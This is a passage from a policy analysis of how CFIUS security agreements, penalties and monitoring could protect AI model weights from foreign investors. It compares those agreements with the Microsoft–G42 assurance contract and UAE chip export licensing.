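6. *Only approved employees may use the systems that hold the weights, and copying the weights anywhere else requires two of them.* The fund, or the state behind it, might try to recruit an employee whom it met through the investment. A monitor would check account permissions and access logs, then test whether one employee could copy a harmless file without a second person's approval. Two employees might still work together, or an attacker might find a software flaw that bypasses the permissions.

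7. *The developer will keep its weights and training code in the United States, on a network separate from the one that visitors and ordinary office staff use.* Without separation, a visitor's laptop or a stolen office password could give someone a path to the weights. The evidence would include network diagrams, an inventory of every copy of the weights, and an attempt to reach them from the office network. The separation can't be complete if the developer sells access to the model, because the machines running it have to receive customers' questions.

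8. *An outside auditor whom the agencies have approved will test these controls twice a year and send the full results to the agencies and the developer at the same time.* The developer might otherwise overlook a failure or hide it. Officials would look at the original test results as well as the summary, and check whether the developer had fixed earlier problems. A clean audit in January says little about what happens in March.

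Together, these terms would make the weights harder for the fund to get than the training methods. The developer can keep the weights from the fund entirely, but the agreement lets the fund's employees read some technical documents. If CFIUS thinks the most important methods would fit in a short document, it should probably bar the fund from seeing it.

### Binding the investor and binding the company

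CFIUS can raise an AI developer's general security only through terms that bind the developer. Terms that bind only the fund control one investor's behavior, so they don't protect the model weights from hackers working for another country. A rule that two employees must approve every copy of the weights makes theft harder whether the thief works for the fund, a rival company or a criminal gang.

Even some of those terms have a narrow effect. A security officer who only screens documents for the fund does not prevent an attack over the internet. The access rule, the separate network and the audits protect most broadly because they apply to everyone who might try to reach the weights.

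CFIUS would still have to justify these controls by the risk the deal poses. If a basic access system would keep the fund out, CFIUS would have difficulty justifying a much more expensive one designed to stop the world's best hackers. The general improvement in security is a by-product, and its size depends on how dangerous this investor is.

A much simpler remedy for version C is to remove the fund's right to see the training methods, which would leave it with an ordinary passive stake, as in version A. CFIUS could verify the change by reading the contract, and the developer wouldn't need audits or a new network. This may well be the best answer to the risk from the fund, but it wouldn't make the weights any more secure. For small stakes in AI companies, the easiest remedy will often do nothing for the company's general security.

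CFIUS can require more than divestment. Momentus's co-founders had given up their entire stakes by the time the company announced its final agreement, but it still had to strengthen its security, hire people to provide oversight and appoint a CFIUS-approved director. Momentus later reported that the agreement had ended after about two and a half years of work under outside monitoring.

By law, the Treasury Secretary and the lead agency must periodically review agreements and change or end any that are no longer needed to address a threat. Freshfields reports that most agreements contain a clause allowing this when the duties are "no longer necessary". The firm argues that old agreements waste companies' money and officials' time, especially where newer export and data rules cover the same risks. In his 2025 investment memorandum, President Trump told agencies to stop using "overly bureaucratic,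 complex and open-ended" agreements and to prefer concrete measures with time limits.

A time limit makes sense for tasks such as selling shares or building a separate network. It works less well for guarding model weights, because a developer has to keep updating its software, reviewing who has access and checking new copies for as long as the weights are worth stealing. If the fund sold its 4 percent stake, CFIUS would lose most of its reason for keeping the agreement in force. The developer could then cancel the audits even though it would still hold the same weights.

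## How security agreements are monitored and enforced

The Treasury chooses which CFIUS member agencies monitor each security agreement, and since 2019 the Treasury itself has always been one of them. These agencies report important developments to the rest of CFIUS, which decides whether to penalize a breach.

### What monitoring agencies do

Monitoring may begin with a meeting where officials and the company settle what the terms mean. The company then writes compliance procedures, trains its staff and sends regular reports. It may also have to tell the agencies about actual or suspected violations. Officials can request information, speak to the company's security officer or outside monitor, and inspect the business.

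On a site visit, officials interview senior executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and computer systems, and check who can get into protected rooms and files. At an AI developer, they could compare the list of people allowed to access the model weights with the accounts that actually have access.

The officials who monitor an agreement may not be the ones who negotiated it. When Treasury revised its rules in 2024, one commenter asked for a standard record of how CFIUS and the parties understood each agreement, because staff change, but Treasury didn't add one. If an AI developer and CFIUS agreed in 2026 that "access" to a model means copying its weights, a new official in 2029 might read the word to include remote use. The developer would then have to argue for the original meaning from memory and old emails.

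At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. The monitoring agencies made 40 site visits that year. CFIUS materially modified four agreements or conditions and ended 23.

If each visit concerned a different agreement, officials visited about one in six. At that rate, a company could expect a visit roughly every six years, though officials presumably visit riskier companies more often. Between visits, they depend on auditors, outside monitors and the company's own reports. This works well unless managers want to hide something or nobody at the company knows that a file has left its systems.

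### Fewer new agreements since 2022

CFIUS applied a measure or condition to 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12 percent. Only 15 of these, or 7 percent of all notices, were cleared with an agreement. The 25 also include interim orders, two presidential prohibitions, and deals that the parties abandoned under conditions. The 12 percent figure therefore overstates the chance of getting a deal approved with conditions.

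The number of notices for which CFIUS reported measures or conditions fell from 52 in 2022 (18 percent) to 35 in 2023 (15 percent). This decline began before President Trump told agencies in February 2025 to stop using open-ended agreements, so his policy can't have started it. The policy may have prolonged the decline, but one year of figures isn't enough to separate its effect from that of changes in the deals that parties chose to file.

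From 2022 to 2024, CFIUS cleared 13 percent of transactions with conditions. The 7 percent figure for 2025 is a share of notices rather than transactions, so comparing the two overstates the decline. Excluding the 51 notices that parties withdrew and refiled raises the 2025 share to roughly 10 percent.

The policy may have had more effect on old agreements than on new ones. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions in 2025 and signed agreements in about 18 cases, so the total it monitors probably shrank a little. Ending an agreement doesn't necessarily weaken security, since a company may, for instance, have finished selling the sensitive part of its business. CFIUS doesn't give its reasons for ending individual agreements.

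### Penalties

CFIUS can penalize a party for breaking an agreement or order, for missing a mandatory filing, or for giving it false or incomplete information. The Treasury raised the maximum penalties on December 26, 2024:

| Violation | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Material misstatement, omission or false certification | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Missing a mandatory filing | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater |
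| Breaking a material term of an agreement | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | The greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the value of the violator's interest in the American business at the time of the deal or of the violation |

Each maximum applies to a single violation, so a party that breaks three terms could owe three penalties. The new maximum for breaking an agreement applies only to agreements signed on or after December 26, 2024. Most of the 234 agreements and conditions are older, so the old maximum still applies to them. For agreements made before October 11, 2018, CFIUS must also show that the party acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

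Treasury explained that the $250,000 figure was more than 15 years old, and that the value of a small deal could be too low to deter anyone. Counting the value of the violator's interest at the time of the violation matters most for companies that grow quickly. If a fund pays $50 million for a stake in an AI developer and the stake is worth $300 million when the fund breaks the agreement, the maximum penalty is $300 million.

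A party has 20 business days to ask CFIUS to reconsider a penalty, and CFIUS normally has another 20 to decide.

CFIUS lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024, and none since. The five before 2024 totaled about $3 million, and the four in 2024 totaled almost $88 million. One party paid $1.25 million, then the maximum, for five misstatements that included forged documents and signatures. Under the new rule, the maximum would have been $25 million.

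Of CFIUS's penalties, an $18 million one from 2024 is probably the most relevant to AI companies. An agreement required the parties to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when their deal closed, and they didn't do this properly. CFIUS found that this could have given the foreign buyer access to the assets. The buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary, and CFIUS could waive part of the penalty if the parties carried this out and fixed their other problems. CFIUS doesn't say what the assets were, but if they had been model weights, giving up the interest would not have removed any copy the buyer had already made.

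Many breaches bring no penalty. CFIUS may instead send a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company if it breaks the rules again. It generally does this when the violation was the company's first, was accidental and limited, and did no harm. CFIUS resolved both the network separation and intellectual property failures mentioned earlier with such a letter.

Besides reopening a deal, CFIUS can agree with the company on a plan to fix the violation, require a party to submit its future reviewable deals to CFIUS for up to five years, or seek a court order.

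In 2025 CFIUS formally found in two cases that parties had missed a mandatory filing. It didn't name the parties or say whether they would face a penalty. It was also investigating other possible failures that parties had disclosed themselves. None of the nine penalties on its public list is for a missed filing, and CFIUS has previously responded to a first offense with a letter instead of a penalty.

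### T-Mobile

T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. The agreement required it to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to do this between August 2020 and June 2021, and that it didn't report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, and T-Mobile paid $60 million.

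T-Mobile's $60 million fine was the largest penalty CFIUS had ever imposed, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). It was also the first time CFIUS had named a company it penalized, Bloomberg (2024) reported.

T-Mobile attributed the incidents to technical problems while combining its systems with Sprint's. The company said the incidents affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, the data never left the law enforcement community, and it had reported the problem "in a timely manner". CFIUS's finding contradicts the last point. Neither T-Mobile nor CFIUS said that Deutsche Telekom or a foreign government had obtained the data.

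The case shows that CFIUS will punish a company for poor security even without evidence that the foreign owner exploited it. A developer bound by similar terms therefore has a reason to protect its weights from everyone, not just its foreign owner. But CFIUS didn't send its first penalty notice until 2023, about two years after the last violation, and the case ended in 2024. By then, someone who copied model weights in June 2021 would have had three years to use them.

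### TikTok's proposed agreement

CFIUS began questioning ByteDance in 2019 about its purchase of Musical.ly. ByteDance and TikTok challenged President Trump's 2020 divestment order in court, but the case was paused in 2021 while the two sides looked for another solution. Negotiations produced scores of drafts, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024).

TikTok made its last proposal in August 2022. A redacted copy is in the Supreme Court (2024) record. The main safeguards were:

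- **A separate American unit.** TikTok U.S. Data Security would limit ByteDance's influence over the American service, and the government would approve its key managers.
- **Limits on data.** ByteDance could get most personal information about American users only under special procedures. It could still receive public posts, certain technical fields and data that users had agreed to share.
- **Outside inspection.** Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the protected data and inspect the source code, including the engine that recommends videos.
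- **A shutdown power.** The government could order TikTok to stop the service temporarily in certain cases, for example if it used code that nobody had reviewed.

The *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) called these safeguards unprecedented. TikTok voluntarily implemented some of them.

The government rejected the proposal anyway. Under its terms, some American data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives could still have directed TikTok's American business. Officials doubted that the American unit would resist pressure from its parent, and they thought the shutdown power was too narrow. They also believed they couldn't monitor the agreement well enough to deter violations, so they would have had to trust ByteDance to comply.

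Oracle's inspection of TikTok's code was the proposal's most important technical safeguard and its weakest point. The software had roughly two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review, according to a Justice Department declaration cited by Senator Markey (2026). The proposal gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. Meanwhile, ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would keep writing new code.

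The government also objected that harmless and harmful uses can depend on the same code, and more inspectors wouldn't have resolved that objection. For example, TikTok has a feature that lets staff promote chosen videos. An inspector can confirm that the feature works as described, but can't tell from the code whether staff will use it to promote a singer or a political message.

The separation of staff was also hard to maintain in daily work. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the American unit had its own version of the company's messaging system on Oracle's servers, but rarely used it because colleagues elsewhere couldn't join. Instead, they used a version that ByteDance controlled in China. These are the accounts of a few people, but any agreement that limits communication could face the same problem, because employees who need to talk to the other side to do their jobs will find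 another channel.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. TikTok argued in court that its proposed agreement would have been enough. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law without testing the safeguards. It held that the dispute was mostly about judgment rather than fact, and that judges shouldn't replace the government's assessment of a security risk with their own. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The case is therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to trust, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would have failed.

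### What happened to TikTok afterward

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law. In January 2026, ByteDance moved much of the American business into a joint venture. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent of the venture, and American and other investors, including Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, hold 80.1 percent, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). ByteDance also kept separate American companies for e-commerce and some other commercial work.

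ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. Silver Lake published the venture's commitments to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's American cloud, and continuously review the source code with Oracle's help. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement closely resembles the one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

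Under the 2022 proposal, ByteDance would have owned the whole American business. It now has a minority stake, and the venture makes its own decisions about content moderation. But the hardest technical problem remains, since outsiders still have to check a very large body of software from ByteDance.

Officials and critics disagree about whether TikTok's new ownership is enough. The Justice Department (2026) concluded in July that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm and security program. The White House budget office then allowed TikTok on government devices again in *Rescission of M-23-13*, a memorandum by its director (Vought, 2026).

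Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law, argued in May that the license is the kind of continuing "operational relationship" that Congress meant to forbid. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson for the House China committee had earlier objected to any algorithm shared with ByteDance. Investors in TikTok's competitors have sued, and in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) they allege that ByteDance can still take data from American users and push propaganda to them. The investors have money at stake, though a former employee has asked to join them.

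Markey also described a problem with code review. ByteDance could send an update that fixes a serious security flaw but also changes the algorithm in a harmful way. If the venture installed the update immediately, it might miss the harmful change, but if it spent weeks checking, users would remain exposed to the flaw. The venture had published little about how it would handle such a choice or which parts of the algorithm it would retrain.

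### U.S. Steel and the golden share

President Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, after the second CFIUS review. The two companies announced that Nippon would invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028 and that the US government would receive a "golden share", which gives its holder special powers over a company. The government can appoint one independent director. U.S. Steel also needs consent from the President, or someone he chooses, before it reduces the promised investment, changes its name, moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfers production or jobs abroad, or, in some cases, closes or idles American plants.

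Part of this fits the usual idea of mitigation. Section 721 directs CFIUS to consider domestic production needed for national defense, and a foreign owner might close an American mill to protect mills in its own country. A veto over closures addresses that risk directly. CFIUS has also used other agreements to secure supplies for the government and to reserve government rights in case a company leaves a line of business.

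Other terms are much harder to connect to a security risk. The supply of steel for warships doesn't obviously depend on the company's name or on keeping its headquarters in Pittsburgh. These terms look more like industrial policy, and the law allows conditions only for security risks that arise from the deal. Nobody has much reason to challenge them in court, because the companies agreed to them to complete the purchase.

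The golden share's duration is a separate problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share perpetual, which is hard to reconcile with CFIUS's duty to end agreements that are no longer needed and with the preference for time limits that the President had announced four months earlier. If Nippon sold U.S. Steel to an American company, the risk from foreign ownership would disappear, but a perpetual share would still give the government the same vetoes, which would then be hard to describe as mitigation.

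A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a merger or a new data center abroad, but it would be less useful for protecting model weights. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so the government might not notice, whereas it would soon learn that a steel mill had closed, even if the company tried to keep it quiet.

### Can outsiders verify complex software?

The argument for security agreements is good if the duties are simple. An official can check whether a company has a security director, whether a buyer has sold its shares on time, or whether a visitor signed in. CFIUS has caught and penalized failures of the first two kinds. Agreements also put people inside the company who must report problems. T-Mobile improved its compliance after it was penalized. Without agreements, CFIUS would have to choose between blocking a useful investment and accepting the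 whole risk.

They can also argue that an agreement can work without making violations impossible. A fairly small chance of discovery may be enough to deter an investor with a $2 billion stake, since the penalty for one violation under the new rule could be as large as the stake.

Skeptics argue that enforcement depends on discovering violations, which is hard to do in software. The company knows its systems far better than any inspector does, and it changes them every day. Code review is even less informative for AI than for ordinary programs, because much of a model's behavior comes from its weights, which nobody can read like written instructions. A foreign government may also care less than an ordinary investor about losing money, so even a very large penalty might not deter it.

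TikTok is the skeptics' best example, but it differs from a foreign fund's small stake in an American AI developer because ByteDance wrote the software. Inspectors would have had to look for hidden harm in code written by the party they distrusted. A fund that owns 4 percent of a developer normally writes none of its code, so officials need to find out only whether the fund can get the model's weights or the training methods. That is a narrower question than everything the model might do, and the developer usually has its own reasons to help answer it.

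Checking compliance through access logs can be difficult because complicated software produces the logs, and an administrator or a skilled attacker may be able to alter them. Skeptics of this monitoring have a much stronger case if the foreign investor also supplies the developer's chips, runs its data center or maintains its software, because the investor would then have technical access that no shareholder agreement gave it.

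The public record doesn't show how often agreements fail. CFIUS publishes the number of agreements and site visits, but not the number of violations it finds or how it finds them. Nine penalties in seven years could mean that most companies comply, or that CFIUS misses or forgives most breaches. None of the published penalty descriptions identifies an AI developer or mentions model weights. The record does show that CFIUS detects some serious failures and can force companies to correct them, though often only after the protected information has been exposed for months.

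## The Microsoft–G42 assurances

When Microsoft bought a stake in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, many people in Washington feared that American AI technology would leak to China through G42. CFIUS often deals with such worries, but it couldn't review this purchase because the money was leaving the United States. Instead, Microsoft and G42 signed a security agreement with each other after consulting closely with the American and Emirati governments.

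### The April 2024 deal

According to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, which the UAE's national security adviser oversees, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft announced that the two companies would sell cloud and AI services in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and would support a $1 billion fund to train developers. In May they added a project in Kenya, where G42 and its partners would build a data center to run Azure.

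CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written after a group of American researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, describes the commercial case for local data centers. Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data inside the country, so Microsoft needed data centers there to win customers with such data. G42's health business alone had already collected about 700,000 DNA samples. G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

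### G42's Chinese ties

G42 had bought servers and other data center equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States has blacklisted. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). A G42 representative told CSIS researchers that the company had also sold its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers the month before.

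Some evidence suggests that G42 removed the equipment. Its representatives valued the scrapped Chinese hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei machines.

The sale of the Chinese investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, which the same national security adviser oversees. CSIS called this a reorganization rather than a true divestment. The state telecommunications company e& also continued to work with Huawei, and as of 2021 it owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that was building Microsoft's data centers.

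The researchers relied heavily on private interviews with Emirati officials and with executives of the two companies, and the UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs. Their doubts about Lunate and e& are therefore stronger evidence than the assurances they heard.

### Why this was not a CFIUS case

Microsoft's purchase gave G42 no shares, votes or board rights in any American business, so CFIUS had nothing to review. The separate US rules on outbound investment don't give CFIUS power over such a deal either. CFIUS did review G42's purchase of a stake in Cerebras, an American company.

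The government's leverage over Microsoft and G42 came mainly from export licenses. Microsoft needed the Commerce Department's permission to ship advanced AI chips to the Emirati data centers, and officials could withhold the licenses until they were satisfied with the security arrangements. They could also bargain with the UAE directly, since its leaders wanted American technology and told the CSIS researchers that they saw separation from China in AI as a condition of getting it.

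Smith called the government's part in the arrangement "informal" in a May 2024 interview for Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. He added that with then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something."

Commerce controlled the export of chips, but in May 2024 no American regulation restricted the export of AI models, so Microsoft did not need a license to export model weights. Officials could still try to protect the weights through the conditions of a chip license, because Microsoft needed the chips to run its models in the UAE.

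### What the assurance agreement covers

The **Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement** is a contract between Microsoft and G42, although its name suggests a pact between the United States and the UAE. According to Reuters, each company had to give security assurances to its home government, but in May 2024 the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology. Microsoft (2025) later described the contract as a binding framework "between two private companies".

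The distinction matters if someone breaks the agreement, because a government can usually enforce a contract only if it is a party or the contract gives it rights. Nothing the companies have published establishes that either government could sue.

Neither company has published the text. Their statements and press reports do reveal some of the safeguards:

- **Standards.** Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI.
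- **Business partners.** G42 and its affiliates don't do business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted people and companies.
- **Customers.** G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, and may not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models.
- **Uses.** G42 reportedly may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.
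- **Internal checks.** A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and the two companies' teams review progress every week.
- **Government oversight.** The companies carry out their commitments with "support and oversight" from both governments.

Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), a joint announcement with G42, describes the screening policy, the committee and the oversight. It presents screening as G42's corporate policy, so the policy may not be part of the contract, and G42 might be free to change it.

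Screening against a list also catches only the names on it. A Chinese laboratory could rent computing power through a new company in Dubai that no American agency has heard of. The duty to know the customer is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness depends on how thoroughly G42 investigates. G42 would have to find out who owns the Dubai company, who pays its bills and what it is training.

The public doesn't know how long the agreement lasts, which models and chips it covers, or what counts as a breach. "Oversight" could mean that American officials inspect the data centers and read the audit reports, or only that Microsoft briefs them from time to time. The companies haven't published any audit results.

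### The possible second phase

Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase in which Microsoft would export crucial components of AI technology, including model weights. He gave no firm timeline and said the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights. Microsoft executives said the two companies might later take the technology to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt.

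Encryption could protect weights on a disk or during shipment, but a chip has to use the unencrypted weights to produce an answer. In 2024 Microsoft had no way to keep weights encrypted during use, and Smith thought the promising methods were at least a year away. An attacker with deep enough access to a running server might therefore be able to copy the weights.

One alternative was a "vault within a vault". Microsoft would physically separate the part of a data center that held the AI chips and weights, and restrict who could enter it. A Khazna technician might then repair the cooling system without getting near the servers. This would make it harder to steal a disk or attach a device to a machine. It would do much less against someone who broke in over the network, or against a Microsoft employee with permission to enter the inner vault.

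Smith's answers show that the companies signed the agreement before they knew how to solve its hardest security problem. That isn't necessarily reckless, since Microsoft could wait to send any weights until it had a solution. But a promise to meet American standards gives little assurance when those standards aren't good enough. CSIS cites an analysis by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting weights requires much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers had achieved anywhere, including in the United States.

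### Objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch still hadn't given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the agreement. He told Reuters he worried the safeguards wouldn't protect American technology from Chinese espionage, given the Chinese Communist Party's interests in the UAE.

The House Select Committee on the CCP set out its position that July in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024). It acknowledged that the deal could be "very positive" for American business and for relations with the UAE. But it had found in January that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese firms involved in state surveillance and military research, and it feared that the partnership could become a back door to American technology. The committee asked the National Intelligence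 Council, which prepares assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine the risks, and wanted the government to let the agreement proceed only after that review.

A CFIUS case would routinely have included a threat analysis before the deal closed. No law required one for Microsoft's investment, which the company had announced three months before the committee published its summary. Congress could pressure Commerce over the chip licenses, but no review of the investment was pending.

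Microsoft replied that the agreement contained safeguards for its technology and that G42 would have to comply with US rules as they changed. Microsoft also said it welcomed a debate about new law. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company had made a strategic decision to work with American partners and understood that it would have to follow US government requirements. A Commerce Department spokesperson said any transfer would be subject to export controls, including "potential future controls".

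Commerce's answer was sound for chips, because the license requirement already existed. For model weights, its answer was effectively that a rule might come later. Commerce issued that rule in January 2025 but never enforced it.

Microsoft later reported that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response to their suggestions. McCaul's complaint was about the executive branch, so it doesn't contradict Microsoft's account. Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell which suggestions Microsoft accepted.

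### Chip licenses and the agreements between governments

The United States and the UAE reached a cooperation agreement on AI in September 2024, five months after Microsoft and G42 signed theirs. Late that year, the Biden administration reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Microsoft used its licenses from this period to build up computing power equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that Microsoft uses as a unit of measurement.

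In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a broader AI partnership. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it included a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 and American technology companies would build and operate. The campus would have about 31 times the capacity of the three data centers that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft. In September 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were still negotiating with G42 to become tenants, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks cited in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

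The 2024 contract binds only Microsoft and G42. If Google ran its models at the campus, Google's own contracts and whatever the two governments had agreed would have to protect the weights.

The Trump administration at first trusted American companies more than G42. In September 2025 it approved licenses for Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which would nearly quadruple its earlier total. Trump had said the most advanced chips wouldn't leave the United States, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). G42 was reportedly left out of the first approvals for the new partnership, and a spokesperson said in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* that it could safely own such chips. Microsoft described its own approval as a first step for Emirati access, according to the headline of Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE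 AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

Emirati access came within a year. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership had arrived. On July 10, 2026, Commerce put the UAE in a more trusted group of countries and let certain buyers there receive advanced AI chips without a license. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats them differently:

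| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Wider exception for other sensitive goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
| Microsoft, OpenAI and six other listed American companies | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Companies not on the list | No | No | Not applicable |

If G42 and Core42 haven't become American companies by April 6, 2027, they must apply for approval again. Commerce also said it intended to "favorably review" chip license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company.

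Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. After such a sale, CFIUS could still review G42's American investments if the UAE government kept control through veto rights or board seats attached to its remaining shares.

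#### Suspicion about the reasons for approval

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family.

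*American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, alleges corruption. It states that officials and entities linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration, with the backing of the UAE's national security adviser. It counts at least ten later administration decisions that benefited the UAE.

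The order of events doesn't prove that the investment caused the decisions. The administration gave other reasons for the July rule, including military cooperation against Iran and the UAE's own export controls. Still, officials may have had political or financial reasons to approve chips regardless of G42's security, so their willingness to do so is weaker evidence that its security is good.

### Evidence on compliance

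Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from G42, Microsoft and the Emirati government. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center built for Microsoft and found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its controls matched ordinary American commercial standards. They couldn't fully verify the controls, and they noted that such standards mostly guard against privacy violations and cybercrime, not a determined foreign intelligence service. Semafor had reported in September 2024 that contractors for the US Defense Department audited the Microsoft-operated data centers for weaknesses China could exploit, but the results are not public.

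G42 has since started to build what it calls a Common Operating Picture, a monitoring system for the American chips it uses. The UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot that tracks every workload cryptographically and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system and called it voluntary.

If it works as described, the system could expose a restricted Chinese company that was training a model in Abu Dhabi. It might not expose the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them from storage and run the model in another country on chips outside the system.

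Encryption that protects Emirati customers' privacy may also make monitoring harder. Core42 encrypts data on its version of Azure so that foreign governments can't read it, even if they obtain the files under their own laws. An American inspector might see that a customer had used 5,000 chips for a month but be unable to read the data they processed. The inspector would have to infer from the customer's identity and pattern of use whether the work was allowed.

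G42's 2024 promise to keep Chinese firms from training models no longer depends only on its contract with Microsoft, because Commerce issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described this remote use as a dangerous loophole.

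#### Are there weights in the UAE?

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open-source ones. A chip needs a model's weights in memory to run it, so copies of some closed models are very likely in Emirati data centers. However, Microsoft didn't name the models, and it might send some requests to servers in other countries.

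Microsoft can run a model in its own cloud and let G42's customers send it questions without giving them or G42 the weights. Microsoft can keep the passwords and encryption keys. The public record contains no evidence that G42 has received the weights of a leading closed American model, or that anyone has stolen weights from the UAE.

But hosting the weights does create part of the risk that Smith discussed in 2024. They are in a country whose government could pressure local staff or send officials into the building, and a G42 subsidiary develops the data centers. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether it built the "vault within a vault" or found a way to encrypt the weights while its chips use them.

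Companies have generally not needed a license to send a leading model's weights to the UAE since November 2026, when the Commerce Department removed its export-control entry for model weights.

### Comparison with a CFIUS agreement

Like a CFIUS agreement, the assurances can limit access, require security standards and provide for audits. The two differ greatly in who can enforce them.

| | CFIUS agreement | Microsoft–G42 assurances |
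|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | A contract between two companies, supported by export controls |
| Publicity | Usually confidential, though some companies have disclosed theirs | Text unpublished; the companies have described some terms |
| Monitoring | Federal agencies, which can inspect the business and require outside auditors | A joint company committee, with government oversight of unknown depth |
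| Penalties | Fines by CFIUS, which can reach the value of the deal or more | Financial penalties that Microsoft can impose on G42 |
| After a breach | CFIUS can require a plan to fix the problem, go to court or, for a serious breach, reopen the deal | Microsoft can take G42 to arbitration; Commerce can restrict exports |

Microsoft can enforce its penalties through arbitration in London and could seize G42's assets in many countries, according to Reuters. It therefore doesn't have to rely on Emirati courts to act against a company that the UAE's national security adviser oversees. This could be an advantage over an American fine, which the U.S. government might struggle to collect from a foreign company with few assets in the United States.

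Microsoft has reasons not to use this power, since it owns part of G42, sells services to it and depends on its subsidiary for data centers. A large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in G42, and Microsoft might lose business across the region. CFIUS officials don't own shares in the companies they monitor, though they may be overworked or slow. Arbitration is usually private, so the public might never learn of a breach. There is also no public explanation of who would penalize Microsoft if its own staff broke the rules.

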